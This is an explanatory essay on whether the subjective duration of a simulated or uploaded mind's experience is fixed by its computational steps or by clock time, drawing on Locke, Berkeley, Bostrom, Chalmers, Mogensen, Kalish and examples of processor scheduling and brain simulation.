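# Whether experienced time is fixed by computational steps or by clock time

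## Three ways to measure how long a mind's experience lasts

The subjective duration of an experience is how long it lasts for the one who has it. For humans, it is usually close to clock time, because all human brains work at roughly the same speed. But if a mind ran as a computer program, its operators could run it fast, slowly, or in bursts with long pauses. Philosophers disagree about whether the subjective duration of such a mind's experience would depend on the program's steps or on clock time.

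A computer model of a whole brain in a simulated room could advance in steps of one millisecond, calculating the next state of every modelled neuron at each step. One simulated hour would then take 3.6 million steps, which a fast machine might compute in 3.6 seconds and a slow one in 32 hours. Both machines would compute the same steps in the same order, with the same numbers. If the model is conscious and spends that hour reading a novel, how long does its experience last?

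One measure is clock time, which is what an ordinary clock beside the brain or hardware shows. It is 3.6 seconds in one run and 32 hours in the other. (Relativity requires a more careful notion, proper time, but the two agree for a computer on a desk.) A second measure is simulated time, the time that passes inside the modelled process. It equals the number of steps multiplied by the interval each step represents, and it is one hour in both runs. The third is felt duration, which is how long the subject experiences the hour as lasting. An engineer can read clock time off a clock and simulated time off a counter, but has no such readout for felt duration.

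Felt duration is also distinct from judged duration, which is how long the subject believes something lasted. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) imagines someone in pain for six minutes who believes before, during and ever afterwards that it never went on for more than five. The false belief does not shorten the pain. There is some evidence that feeling and judging duration are different in people. For sounds of up to about half a minute, reports of time passing quickly or slowly are unrelated to estimates of how long the sound lasts, though the two are related for longer sounds. Mogensen points out that this evidence has limits. Some people may report that time passed quickly only because they looked at a clock and found it later than expected. The reports also concern departures from what is normal for that person. A mind that had always run a thousand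 times as fast as a brain would presumably find its hours ordinary, so asking it whether time was passing slowly would not tell us how its hour compares with ours. Mogensen therefore proposes looking for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asking whether its normal value is different in other kinds of mind.

### States, schedules and three answers

Some notation helps here. Write s(0) for the state in which the model starts, s(1) for its state after one step, and so on up to s(N), where N is 3,600,000 in the example. If each step represents an interval d, here one millisecond, then the simulated time after k steps is k × d. The clock comes in only with the schedule, t(k), which is the clock time at which the machine finishes step k, counted from t(0) = 0. The speed ratio is the number of simulated seconds that the machine completes per second of clock time. Between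 step i and a later step j it is

speed ratio = (j − i) × d / (t(j) − t(i)),

which is the slope of the line on a graph of simulated time against clock time. The fast machine takes a microsecond over each step and has a ratio of 1,000. The slow machine takes 32 milliseconds and has a ratio of 1/32. Both lines are straight, but they need not be: if an operator stops the machine overnight, the line is flat until morning.

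The two runs have the same states, s(k), and differ only in their schedule, t(k). So the puzzle about the hour is whether t(k) affects how long the experience lasts, once the s(k) are given.

Most people who ask whether experienced time depends on computational steps or clock time already accept, at least for the sake of argument, some form of computational functionalism. This is the view that having a conscious experience consists in carrying out the right computation, or at any rate that the computation determines what the experience is. The view doesn't answer the question by itself, because an abstract computation has an order but no durations. State s(2) comes after s(1), but not by any number of seconds. Mogensen notes that the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computing, contains nothing that corresponds to the time the machine spends in a configuration. Durations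 come from implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out. A state transition is defined mathematically as a change from one state to the next, but hardware carries it out by changing many voltages, which takes time. A functionalist still has to decide whether any of this timing is part of "the right computation" or only a fact about the machine.

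On the step view, how long an experience lasts for its subject depends on the sequence of computational states, not on the clock time they take, so the model's hour was an hour on both machines. An early, informal statement of the view comes from an online discussion among utilitarians that Tomasik opened with *Sentience and clock speed* (2011). He wrote there in 2012 that if the algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally however quickly a machine runs them. He was agreeing with Pablo Stafforini, who had suggested that a faster run changes only the "density of experience".

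Density is a useful word here because the step view can seem to contradict itself. Its defenders hold that a faster mind lives through more time, and also that speed makes no difference. Both are true, the first for a fixed stretch of clock time and the second for a fixed computation. In clock time T, a mind running at speed ratio r gets r × T of simulated time, so doubling the speed doubles the amount. But a computation of N steps, each covering d of simulated time, takes only T = N × d / r of clock time. Multiplying this by r gives N × d of simulated time, whatever the speed. Stafforini's own post shows how easy it is to confuse the two cases. He wrote that changing the speed would change the subjective duration of the experience but not the quantity of pain in it.

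On the clock view, an experience lasts for the physical time it occupies, whatever its subject would say. On this view, the fast model had 3.6 seconds of experience that seemed to it like an hour, much as a novel read in an evening can cover forty years. The reasoning is that an experience is an event, and events take up an amount of time that a clock can measure.

On the no-measure view, an extended stretch of experience has no built-in subjective length. The machine completed 3.6 million steps in a certain number of seconds, and there is no further number for how long the experience lasted. The other two views both assume that such a length exists, so this view is not a compromise between them.

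### What a change of speed is supposed to leave alone

People who find it obvious that speed makes no difference may have any of three claims in mind:

- A change of speed leaves the subject's reports the same.
- It leaves the phenomenal character of the experience the same, that is, what it is like for the subject to have it.
- It leaves the amount of experience the same.

Each claim in this list needs a stronger premise than the one above it, which is easy to miss when moving from the first claim to the last.

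The claim about reports requires almost no assumptions. The model's reports are part of the states it goes through, so they will be the same on both machines if the states are. If a simulated friend asks how long the model has been reading, its answer will be "about an hour" on either machine, even if it feels nothing. The only condition is that the inputs are also the same, which is why the simulated room has to speed up and slow down with the brain.

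Connecting the model to the real world breaks that condition. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes an "upload", a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. While the mug is falling, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. It would certainly report that the world had slowed down. But it has received different inputs from a brain watching a mug at normal speed and has gone through different states. The two are therefore different computations, so the example does not directly show what happens when one computation runs at two speeds.

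The claim about character requires computational functionalism and the assumption that the timing of the steps is not part of the computation that matters. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on a particular physical process that must happen within a certain number of milliseconds can accept that the slow machine produces all the right words and still doubt that it feels the same, or feels anything.

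The claim about amount also needs the premise that two runs which are alike in character, state for state, cannot differ in how much experience they contain. The clock view and the step view disagree most clearly over this premise, since a defender of the clock view may accept everything before it. Mogensen is close to that position, although he is writing about welfare. He considers simulations of one person's whole life run at different speeds, and grants for the sake of argument that they all feel exactly alike from the inside. He denies that it follows that the pains and pleasures in them count equally towards how well the life goes.

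The model's report therefore can't help decide between the views. Defenders of the step view, the clock view and the no-measure view all predict that it will output "about an hour" after 32 hours on the slow machine.

### Older versions of the question

The idea that a mind carries its own measure of time is much older than computers. Its natural foil is Isaac Newton, in *Scholium from the Principia*, where absolute time "flows equably without relation to anything external". If time is like that, an experience takes up so much of it and there the matter ends. (The clock view does not need Newton's absolute time, though. It needs only that experiences occupy physical time, however physicists end up describing it.)

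John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) argues, in the chapter *Idea of Duration and its Simple Modes*, that we get our idea of duration from watching our ideas succeed one another. When the train of ideas stops, as in sound sleep, we lose all sense of duration, and no time seems to pass between falling asleep and waking. Locke guessed that the train keeps a fairly steady pace and can speed up or slow down only within limits. His evidence was that we fail to perceive changes that are very fast or very slow. A cannonball crosses a room too fast for anyone to notice that it struck one wall before the other, and the hands of a clock move too slowly for us to see them move. He therefore called the train of ideas "the measure and standard of all other successions". But Locke did not hold the step view, because he separated our measures of duration from duration itself, which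 he wrote goes on "in one constant, equal, uniform course". If Adam and Eve had slept through a whole day and night, those twenty-four hours would still have passed, even though they would have been missing from the couple's account of time.

In 1710, George Berkeley kept the train of ideas but rejected the uniform course. He found that he could form no idea of time apart from the succession of ideas in his mind. He concluded that time is nothing apart from that succession, and that we must therefore estimate the duration of any finite mind by the number of ideas or actions that succeed one another in it. He accepted the consequence that the soul always thinks, since on this account no time passes when it isn't thinking. This is the closest anyone came to the step view before computers, but Berkeley counted ideas because he thought there was no other time to count. Someone who holds the step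 view today can agree that 32 hours passed in the machine room and deny only that those hours measure the experience.

In 1864, according to Mogensen, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that conscious experience is a succession of discrete frames, and that the rate at which they follow one another is our basic standard for measuring time in nature. By that standard, a creature whose moments came ten times as fast as ours would experience ten times as much time in a minute. A flickering lamp looks steady to humans at about 60 flashes a second, while a pied flycatcher can see the flicker up to about 146. The bird's eye clearly resolves time more finely than ours, but this doesn't settle whether the bird experiences more time.

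### Why the question gained weight

Differences in the rate of subjective time are modest between humans, and perhaps even between humans and flycatchers, but they could be enormous with software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that at a thousand times human speed, one second of clock time is about 17 minutes of subjective time, and that at a million times, a subjective year passes in 31 seconds. If a court sentenced an upload to four years in prison for a crime, the prisoner might experience millennia if the sentence were measured by the clock, or be released after a couple of days if it were measured in subjective time. They propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which says that where the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, what counts is its subjective duration. They acknowledge that they do not argue for this principle, but they insist that a change in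 the rate of subjective time is different from a mistake about time, such as thinking it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. Somebody on a stimulant, whose thoughts race, may feel that more time has passed than really has, but the drug has probably not sped up the brain's basic computations by much. More likely, it makes the brain flit from thought to thought and spend less subjective time on each.

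Bostrom, one of the pair, did give an argument in an earlier paper, *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006). He asked whether a desire should count for more if someone has held it for a long time, and answered that, other things equal, its weight is proportional to its subjective duration. He divided a life into "point-individuals", brief segments of subjective time (a minute each, say), and proposed that the number of them per hour of clock time is proportional to the clock speed of the computer on which the mind runs. This measure doesn't depend on the number of thoughts. If you hold a single unchanging idea for an hour in deep meditation, your neurons are busy throughout and, on his account, subjective time passes. Locke doubted that anyone could do this, and thought that the hour would vanish as it does in sleep.

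Bostrom's argument for using subjective time begins with an upload that is switched off with its state saved in memory. If clock time were the right measure, an upload could give any of its desires as much weight as it liked by having itself switched off for long enough, which Bostrom considers absurd. He then observes that a slow upload can be thought of as a fast upload that pauses after every processor cycle. If long pauses add no weight, neither do very short ones, so a slow run counts for no more than a fast run with the same number of cycles.

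Whether the argument about pausing extends to slowness seems to depend on the hardware. In a chip that an engineer has clocked down, the switches flip about as fast as before and then wait for the next tick, so the slow run is a fast run with gaps in it. In a machine built from slow switches, something is changing all the time, and there may be no gap to leave out. Bostrom assumes from the start that some form of computationalism is true, which makes the difference between these machines look unimportant. A defender of the clock view has no reason to grant this assumption, and can accept that a halted machine feels nothing while holding that a machine that works slowly feels for as long as it works.

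## Why running a mind faster or slower might leave its experience unchanged

Bostrom's argument about pauses treats a slow run as a fast run with gaps in it, which suits some hardware better than other hardware. A more general argument ignores how the machine spends its time and starts from the states that the program passes through:

1. If a program starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same steps, it passes through the same states at every speed.
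2. The subject's reports, memories and judgements are among those states.
3. The computation, meaning the states and their order, determines what the experience is like.
4. Therefore the experience, including its apparent length, is the same at every speed.

Premise 1 of the invariance argument describes how ordinary computers behave, provided that the engineers take some care. A program that draws random numbers must get the same ones on every run, and a program that would normally read the machine's clock must read a count of simulated time instead. Premises 1 and 2 establish the claim about reports. The claim about the character of experience also needs premise 3, which combines computational functionalism with the assumption that timing doesn't matter.

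In the conclusion, "apparent length" can cover both judged duration, which requires only premises 1 and 2, and felt duration, which also requires premise 3. It can't cover how much experience the run contained, because none of the premises is about amounts. To reach a conclusion about amounts, the step view also needs the equal-amount premise, which says that two runs with the same states in the same order contain the same amount of experience. The step view and the clock view disagree about this premise.

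### Why the mind would not notice

Suppose the model reading its novel on the slow machine thinks at step 2,000,000 that the afternoon is dragging. That thought is part of the model's state. The fast machine computed no such thought at that step, so the two runs have different states, which contradicts the assumption that their states match. The same is true of a vague restlessness if it affects what the model later says, does or remembers. To notice a change of speed, the model would have to enter a different state, and changing the speed alone doesn't cause that.

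Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, draws the same conclusion about any simulation with no connection to the outside world. The minds inside it can measure time only against other simulated events, which all slow down together. Salom, a physicist, imagines a wind-driven wooden device that runs the simulation by marking Xs and Os in sand. It draws one picture of the simulated world for each tenth of a second of simulated time, and might take a thousand years per picture. At that speed, about three trillionths of normal, an hour of reading in the simulation would take 36 million years.

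Salom concludes that the device and its symbols could support the same kind of experience as a silicon computer. This conclusion rests not only on the impossibility of noticing a difference but also on his earlier argument that, if classical physics can explain consciousness, two agents that behave alike in the relevant ways must either both have experience or both lack it. That claim plays the same role as premise 3. He then argues that if marks in sand can feel pain, so can the writing out of a long number. He takes this as a reason to doubt that classical physics can explain consciousness, not as support for computational functionalism. Anyone who finds the sand example unbelievable can likewise reject the conclusion of the invariance argument, and therefore premise 3.

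But neither a failure to notice a change nor the model's reports can show whether the step view or the clock view is correct. If a table and the only ruler available both shrink by half, the table is smaller even though its measured length stays the same.

### From a change of material to a change of speed

A better defence of premise 3 might come from two thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a system's experiences depend on its functional organization and not on what it is made of. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) A description of a functional organization lists the system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Chalmers holds that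 two systems have experiences exactly alike in quality if they share this organization in enough detail to share all their capacities for behaviour.

Chalmers's principle applies to a change of speed only once somebody has decided how to match the times at which the two systems are compared. Although the word "previous" fixes an order but no duration, Chalmers also requires the systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question, because otherwise his sleeping twin would share his organization. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, words the condition as "corresponding states at corresponding times". This condition causes no problem when a brain and its silicon duplicate run side by side at the same speed. But two seconds after the start, the fast machine from the novel example has finished step 2,000,000 and the slow machine has finished step 62. The machines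 go through corresponding states if they are matched by step number, but not if they are matched by the clock. The thought experiments behind the principle therefore need adapting to cover a change of speed.

In the fading qualia argument, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, and then a series of systems in which silicon chips replace more and more of his neurons. If the all-silicon system at the end feels nothing, then either replacing a single neuron switches off a rich experience, a jump unlike any in the known laws of nature, or the experience fades along the way. Chalmers calls the system halfway along Joe. If experience fades, Joe sees a tepid pink while exclaiming at the bright red uniforms, and complains of a throbbing headache when he has only a mild twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers grants that this is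 logically possible, but finds it so implausible that he concludes the silicon system is conscious.

We can adapt the argument by replacing the series of brains with a series of speeds. At one end, the model runs as fast as a brain. At the other, it takes a thousand years to compute a tenth of a second of brain activity. If it is conscious at the fast end but not at the slow end, its experience either stops abruptly at some speed or fades as the machine slows. If it fades, then at some speed the model sees pink and calls it bright red. This version is in one way simpler than the original, because it only requires changing the machine's speed, not building a working hybrid of neurons and chips.

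The adapted version also shares the original's weak points. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning, and that defining a malfunction purely in terms of functional organization begs the question. Mogensen's own answer is that there may be no such person as Joe. As chips replace neurons, it could become indeterminate whether the subject is having the original vivid experience, while it remains determinate that he is having no other. His experience would then neither turn pink nor stop at a particular neuron. This answer assumes that an experience is a single pattern of activity across the brain, so that replacing some of the neurons doesn't produce a different, duller pattern. A critic could make a similar argument about speed. If consciousness requires neurons to fire within a few milliseconds of one another, "a few" has no exact boundary,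 and there may be speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the model feels anything.

These disputes are about whether a slow run feels like anything, or feels duller than a fast one. The adapted argument is much weaker when applied to duration. On the clock view, the experience of reading the novel lengthens in exact proportion to the slowdown, with no abrupt jump and no fading of its colours. The model does believe that its experience lasted an hour when, on this view, it lasted 32. A defender of the step view may say that this mistake is as bad as Joe's, but Joe is wrong about qualities he is experiencing at that moment, and nobody experiences a whole hour at one moment. People who misjudge how long a pain lasted are not out of touch with their experience in the way that Joe is.

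The dancing qualia argument concerns two conscious systems whose experiences might differ in character. Suppose that a woman sees an apple as red and that her silicon duplicate would see it as green. Somewhere in the series of systems between them, two neighbours must see the apple in markedly different colours, and an experimenter could switch her back and forth between those two. The switch changes only a small part of her brain (Chalmers's limit is a tenth), so that she remains the same subject. The apple would look to her alternately red and green while she kept reporting that it was red. Chalmers originally thought this argument was more powerful than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the latter.

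Changing a model's speed requires no series of intermediate systems, because one adjustment can take the same hardware from a speed ratio of 1,000 to 1/32. If time felt slower to the model at the lower ratio, its experience of time would change abruptly with each such adjustment, and the model would never notice. Someone who can't believe in unnoticed flips between red and green shouldn't believe in this either. The adapted argument therefore gives us a reason to reject the idea that each second feels longer to a slowed mind, but no reason to reject the clock view, which doesn't imply an abrupt change in how time feels. A defender of that view can say that the experience feels the same before and after the slowdown but takes up more seconds afterwards.

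Some philosophers reject the dancing qualia argument even for colours. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it is not absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience, and Dietrich (1998) claims that the argument has a gap that cannot be closed. Their objections seem stronger when the change is in speed, because introspection slows down by the same factor as whatever the subject is introspecting.

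### An experience that comes loose from its conversation

In the bioethics thesis *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish argues from what happens when somebody talks to the slowed mind. Kalish starts from a "modest functionalist claim" that a mind interacts with its surroundings through its brain's functions, and that its conscious reactions go along with the corresponding functional ones. This rules out a mind that only watches its body's life, like a first-person film.

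If a simulated person were slowed to half speed, a ten-minute conversation with her would take twenty minutes, provided you also spoke at half speed to keep her inputs the same. If her experience kept its old pace, it would end after ten minutes, when the conversation was only half finished, and she would experience hearing you say goodbye ten minutes before you said it. If she were sped up instead and her experience failed to keep pace, she would answer you first and experience the exchange later. Kalish calls such an experience "jet lagged" and regards both outcomes as absurd.

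The argument does not depend on computers being conscious, because we can imagine a warlock slowing down an ordinary person with a spell. A sceptic might reply that our experience of time depends on some process that nothing could slow down. Kalish answers that no part of holding a conversation looks like such a process. The obvious physical limits, such as the speed of light, restrict how fast a mind can run, but not how slowly.

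This argument is convincing about when the experience happens. It rules out a mind whose functions run at one pace and whose experience runs at another, and Salom likewise holds that experience is synchronized with the evolution of the system that produces it. But an experience that keeps up with a twenty-minute conversation takes twenty minutes, and a defender of the clock view will agree and add that it therefore lasted twice as long as the original. The step view requires those twenty minutes to contain ten minutes' worth of experience. We can't establish this from the conversation, because the speakers exchange the same words on either view.

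### Simone's life in an hour

Many people find that the most persuasive support for the equal-amount premise is a case that Mogensen describes in order to resist it. Nanoprobes scattered through the nervous system of a newborn called Simone record all her neural activity, down to the molecules, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her life several times, running the same computations at different clock speeds. Some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades. If she lived to 80, a one-hour run would have a speed ratio of about 700,000. Assuming that computers can be conscious, each run creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences.

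None of the Simones could tell her life from the others, so it seems that the pleasures and pains in each life must add up to the same total. If the totals are equal, clock time can't be the right way to measure them, and the best explanation seems to be that felt duration is the right measure.

Kalish makes a similar intuition more personal. Suppose somebody lifts a headset off your head and you discover that your whole life so far was an arcade game lasting a few minutes. Now suppose instead that you played for a few minutes at normal speed, with false memories of decades. You would say the same things on waking from either game, but the one in which you lived through the decades seems to matter far more. The step view can explain this because only that game contained the states of a whole life. But a defender of the clock view can reply that the friendships, work and grief in that game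 could make it matter more even if the experience lasted only a few minutes.

Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that felt duration would be a plausible explanation if the totals were equal, but he denies that we have good reason to think they are. He mainly disputes that the lives are indistinguishable. One person might have six minutes of pain while another has one minute of pain with false memories of the previous five. In the last minute, neither could tell which pain she was having, but in the first five each could have told easily, and the one-minute pain is clearly less bad. So two experiences must be indistinguishable throughout. Mogensen defines this to mean that at every point in either experience, what the subject is experiencing then gives her no way to know that it has a feature the other experience lacks at the same point.

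The phrase "the same point" is hard to apply because we first have to decide how to pair the moments of one life with those of the other. If we pair them by clock time since each run began, the lives are easy to tell apart. Half an hour in, Simone is 40 on the one-hour run and a newborn on the 80-year run. If we pair them by subjective time, the lives match perfectly, but only because we assumed that subjective time is the right way to compare them. Either pairing seems to assume the answer to the question.

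To avoid this, Mogensen considers counting two experiences as indistinguishable if there is *some* one-to-one pairing of their moments under which the subject could not tell paired moments apart. This doesn't favour either kind of time in advance.

### A pain that lasts one second or two

His counterexample is a very simple mind. It begins to exist, feels a pain of constant intensity for one second, and vanishes. It has no memory except a buffer of a few milliseconds, just enough for it to experience the pain as filling a brief present. In a second case the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Pair each time t in the shorter pain with the time f(t) = 2t in the longer one, so that 0.3 seconds goes with 0.6 and 0.5 goes with 1. Every moment of each pain then has exactly one partner in the other. Since the pain is the same at every moment, the mind could never tell partners apart,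 and the two pains count as indistinguishable. Yet the two-second pain is intuitively worse, because it is just like the other at every point and lasts twice as long. Mogensen concludes that experiences which are indistinguishable under some pairing need not count equally. (He refers here to Geoffrey Lee, a philosopher who denies that experience has a subjective measure of length.)

The case does not specify what happens inside the mind, and defenders of the step view can base a reply on this omission. Suppose the mind is a program in which each step represents a millisecond. Its pain could last two seconds of clock time either because the program runs more steps or because it runs the same steps more slowly.

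If a mind runs at the same speed for twice as long, it goes through 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. A defender of the step view can then agree with Mogensen that the longer pain lasts twice as long for its subject. The pairing f(t) = 2t works on clock times because the points of a continuous interval can be paired one-to-one with the points of an interval twice as long. But 1,000 steps can't be paired one-to-one with 2,000. The defender can therefore rule out the counterexample by requiring a pairing of steps and not just of moments.

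If the program takes two seconds because it runs the same 1,000 steps at half speed, f(t) = 2t matches each step of the fast run to the same step of the slow one. Step 300, for example, finishes at 0.3 seconds on the fast run and at 0.6 seconds on the slow one. The intuition that the longer pain is worse seems much weaker here, or at least no stronger than the opposite intuition about Simone. When we imagine a longer pain, we probably imagine an ordinary pain that goes on for longer, which in a brain means more neural firings, not the same firings in slow motion. Our confident judgement is therefore about the version with 2,000 steps, on which the step view and the clock view agree.

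This reply protects the step view from the counterexample, but does it also answer the charge of assuming what needs proving? Only in part. An engineer can pair two runs by step number without having any opinion about subjective time, so the pairing itself is innocent. Inferring equal amounts of experience from it is another matter, since that inference is the equal-amount premise. Simone's case therefore gives the premise no independent support. (Mogensen also rejects an argument for it based on the absence of time from Turing machines.)

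Kalish offers an independent reason, based on how we measure other things that happen in a brain. If a brain processes a certain quantity of a hormone and we slow the brain down, it processes the same quantity over a longer time. Taking a snapshot every second and adding up the hormone in all the snapshots would give a larger figure, but that figure isn't the amount processed. Kalish argues that measuring pain by the clock amounts to adding up snapshots. The comparison is useful, but it depends on pain being like a hormone that the brain processes. By contrast, a fever of 39 degrees that lasts two days is more fever than one that lasts a day, even if the patient's body does everything at half speed. Kalish acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that experience has no obvious unit corresponding to a molecule and that a level of happiness seems different from an amount of consciousness.

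The simple mind also raises a problem for the step view that distinguishing more steps from slower steps doesn't solve. Once its short memory has filled with the same constant pain, the program's state need not change between steps, so nearly all of the 2,000 steps may only recompute the same state. A more efficient program could compute that state once and keep it in memory until the pain was due to end, after one second or two. If repeated steps count towards the length of the pain, the efficient program seems to produce a much shorter pain than the wasteful one, even though the mind is in the same state throughout. If they don't count, two seconds of constant pain last hardly any longer for their subject than one. Kalish, who defends subjective time, lists static mental states of different lengths among the possible counterexamples to it.

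## Sharing a processor and changing speed in mid-run

Every mind in the examples so far has had a machine to itself and run at a steady speed. Ordinary computers rarely work like that. A laptop runs hundreds of programs on a handful of processors by time-slicing, or giving each program a short turn, often a few milliseconds, before moving on to the next.

The scheduler is the part of the operating system that hands out the turns. It loads a program's saved state, including the place where the program left off, and the processor runs the program until a timer goes off. The scheduler then saves the new state and loads the next program's. Because the saved state is exact, the first step of a program's new turn follows from the last step of its previous turn just as it would have without the interruption.

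### Ten minds on one processor

Suppose a processor can run one simulated mind at 20 times normal speed, and an operator uses it to run ten minds in turn, with negligible time lost in switching. If each step represents a millisecond of simulated time, the processor needs 50 microseconds per step. In a turn of 10 milliseconds, a mind runs 200 steps, or 200 milliseconds of simulated time. It then waits 90 milliseconds while the other nine run. A full round therefore takes 100 milliseconds and moves every mind forward by 200. A simulated hour takes 18,000 rounds, which is 30 minutes of clock time, and each mind runs for 3 of those minutes.

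There are three candidates for how long the hour lasts for one of these minds:

| What we count | One mind | All ten minds added together |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Clock time from start to finish | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Clock time the processor spends on the mind | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |

On the step view, the answer is 60 minutes. On the clock view, it could be 30 or 3 minutes, because "the physical time an experience occupies" is ambiguous in the same way as the length of a Test match in cricket, which is five days, or about thirty hours if we count only play. On the no-measure view, all three figures are facts about the run, but none is the length of the experience.

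The 30-minute answer has the odd consequence that adding minds to the processor lengthens the experiences of those already on it. If the operator adds ten more minds, the hour takes 60 minutes of clock time. The original ten then have experiences twice as long, even though the processor does exactly the same work for them in turns of the same length. This is close to the result that Bostrom found absurd, where an upload could add weight to its desires by having itself switched off. A defender of the clock view therefore has some reason to prefer the 3-minute answer.

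But the 3-minute answer makes the length of an experience depend on more than the schedule. Suppose the scheduler shortens each turn to a single step. Each mind then completes one step every 500 microseconds, and the processor works on that mind for only 50 of them. A slower processor that runs only one mind, at twice normal speed, also completes a step every 500 microseconds, but it works on that mind the whole time. The two machines finish every step at the same clock time, so they have the same t(k), but the experience lasts 3 minutes on the shared processor and 30 on the slower one. A defender of the clock view can accept this, since the physical processes are different. But we would then have to know what the hardware was doing between steps before we could say how long any experience lasted.

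### Speeding up halfway through

Now suppose the other nine minds finish when ours is halfway through its simulated hour. Its first 1.8 million steps took 15 minutes of clock time. With the processor to itself, our mind completes the other 1.8 million in a minute and a half. On a graph of simulated time against clock time, the line becomes ten times as steep after 15 minutes.

As with two runs at different steady speeds, nothing inside the run registers the bend. The program computes each state from the one before it by a fixed rule, which we can write as

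s(k + 1) = F(s(k), x(k)),

where x(k) is the input at step k. The clock time t(k) doesn't appear in the rule, so a change in speed can't alter any later state, however abrupt it is. If the mind is listening to a simulated metronome, the metronome ticks evenly throughout.

On the clock view, the first half of the experience lasted ten times as long as the second if we count from start to finish. If we count only the time the processor spent on the mind, both halves lasted a minute and a half. The second count agrees with the step view that the halves were equal, but only because the same processor ran both. Had the operator moved the mind to a processor twice as fast for the second half, that half would have taken 45 seconds of processor time.

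The exceptions are again programs that read the hardware's clock or receive input from outside. If our mind is on the phone to a friend in the ordinary world, the friend seems to talk at half speed before the change and at a twentieth of normal speed after it. The schedule can also affect the mind through a race condition, in which two parts of a program write to the same place in memory, the programmer hasn't fixed which goes first, and the result can depend on the order. A change in the schedule can then alter the program's states even without a clock or outside input, so the invariance argument holds only if the engineers have removed any races.

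Brain simulations normally run at varying speeds because a simulated millisecond in which many neurons fire usually takes longer to compute than a quiet one. Published speed ratios are therefore averages. In 2013, researchers from Japan and Germany used the K computer in Kobe to simulate a network of 1.73 billion simplified neurons, and needed about 40 minutes for one second of activity, a ratio of 1/2,400. In 2025, a team using Fugaku, K's successor, simulated a whole mouse cortex of about nine million much more detailed neurons. This simulation took about 32 seconds per simulated second, the same speed as the slow machine in the novel example.

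BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic (brain-like) system built at Heidelberg University, runs about 1,000 times as fast as biology. Small analogue circuits stand in for the neurons, and their voltages follow similar equations to those for a real neuron's voltage, but change much faster. Because the voltages change continuously, there is no step k to count, and the speed ratio compares how quickly the circuits and the neurons respond. Time-slicing such a system would be difficult because part of its state is electric charge that leaks away, rather than numbers that a scheduler can save and reload.

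### A brain that takes turns with itself

A brain's neurons all work at once, but a single processor can update only one at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a processor that updated one every nanosecond would need 86 seconds to compute one simulated millisecond. To keep the updates from interfering with each other, the program can read from the old values while storing the new ones separately. After 43 seconds, it has computed only half of the new values, so no moment of clock time corresponds to the whole simulated instant. The processor is already dividing its time among neurons, as it would among minds if it ran several.

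Some functionalists may think this difference matters. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but can't use the same methods. If consciousness depends on the method, a serial simulation of a brain might not be conscious even though all its outputs are right. They treat this as a possible constraint on which kinds of machine could be conscious, not as an objection to conscious computers in general. Many machines run operations in parallel.

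If the order of the updates within a step doesn't matter, what does a change of schedule have to preserve? In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave a definition that helps to answer this. He was writing about networks of computers without a shared clock, where it may be impossible to tell which of two events came first. He said that event a "happened before" event b in these cases:

- a and b are in the same process, and a comes earlier in it.
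- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a happened before some third event, which happened before b.

Lamport called two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. His "happened before" relation is a partial order, meaning that it orders some pairs of events and leaves others unordered. It places one event before another only if the first could have influenced the second.

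For a simulated brain, we can treat each neuron as a process and each signal between neurons as a message. If two neurons, A and B, each update twice, there are four updates: A1, B1, A2 and B2. If each neuron affects the other, A2 and B2 each depend on both A1 and B1. Of the 24 possible orders, only four respect these dependencies, because the processor must do A1 and B1, in either order, before it does A2 and B2, in either order. All four give the same results. If the neurons don't affect each other, A1 only has to precede A2, and B1 only has to precede B2, which leaves six possible orders. Two separate minds on one processor are like the unconnected neurons, so the scheduler can interleave their updates in any way that keeps each mind's own updates in order.

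Sharing a processor between minds and simulating one brain serially are therefore the same kind of operation. They differ only in whether the parts that take turns depend on each other. The step view also needs more careful wording than "the sequence of computational states". The sequence s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on is a convenient way to divide up the run, but the partial order of causes is what all permissible schedules share. In the two-neuron case, a defender of the step view should count two steps of experience whichever of the four orders the processor used, even though it performed four updates.

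### When half of a mind runs ahead

Dividing a run into whole states is less natural when parts of the mind advance at different rates. Suppose that the left and right halves of a simulated brain run on separate machines, that each step covers one simulated millisecond, and that a signal takes ten simulated milliseconds to cross between the halves. The machines then need to exchange signals only once every ten steps. Brain simulators use such delays to reduce communication between processors. If the left machine takes 1 millisecond of clock time per step and the right machine takes 3, then 9 milliseconds after an exchange the left half has finished nine steps and the right half has finished three. The left half finishes its tenth step a millisecond later, then waits 20 milliseconds for the right half to catch up.

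If the subject sees a flash with the left half and hears a bang with the right half, both during the ninth step, the left half processes the flash after 9 milliseconds and the right half processes the bang after 27. The subject will still report that they happened together, because all later states are the same as if the machines had run at the same speed. If the right machine needed an hour for each step, the flash and the bang would be about nine hours apart on the clock but still simultaneous in the simulation.

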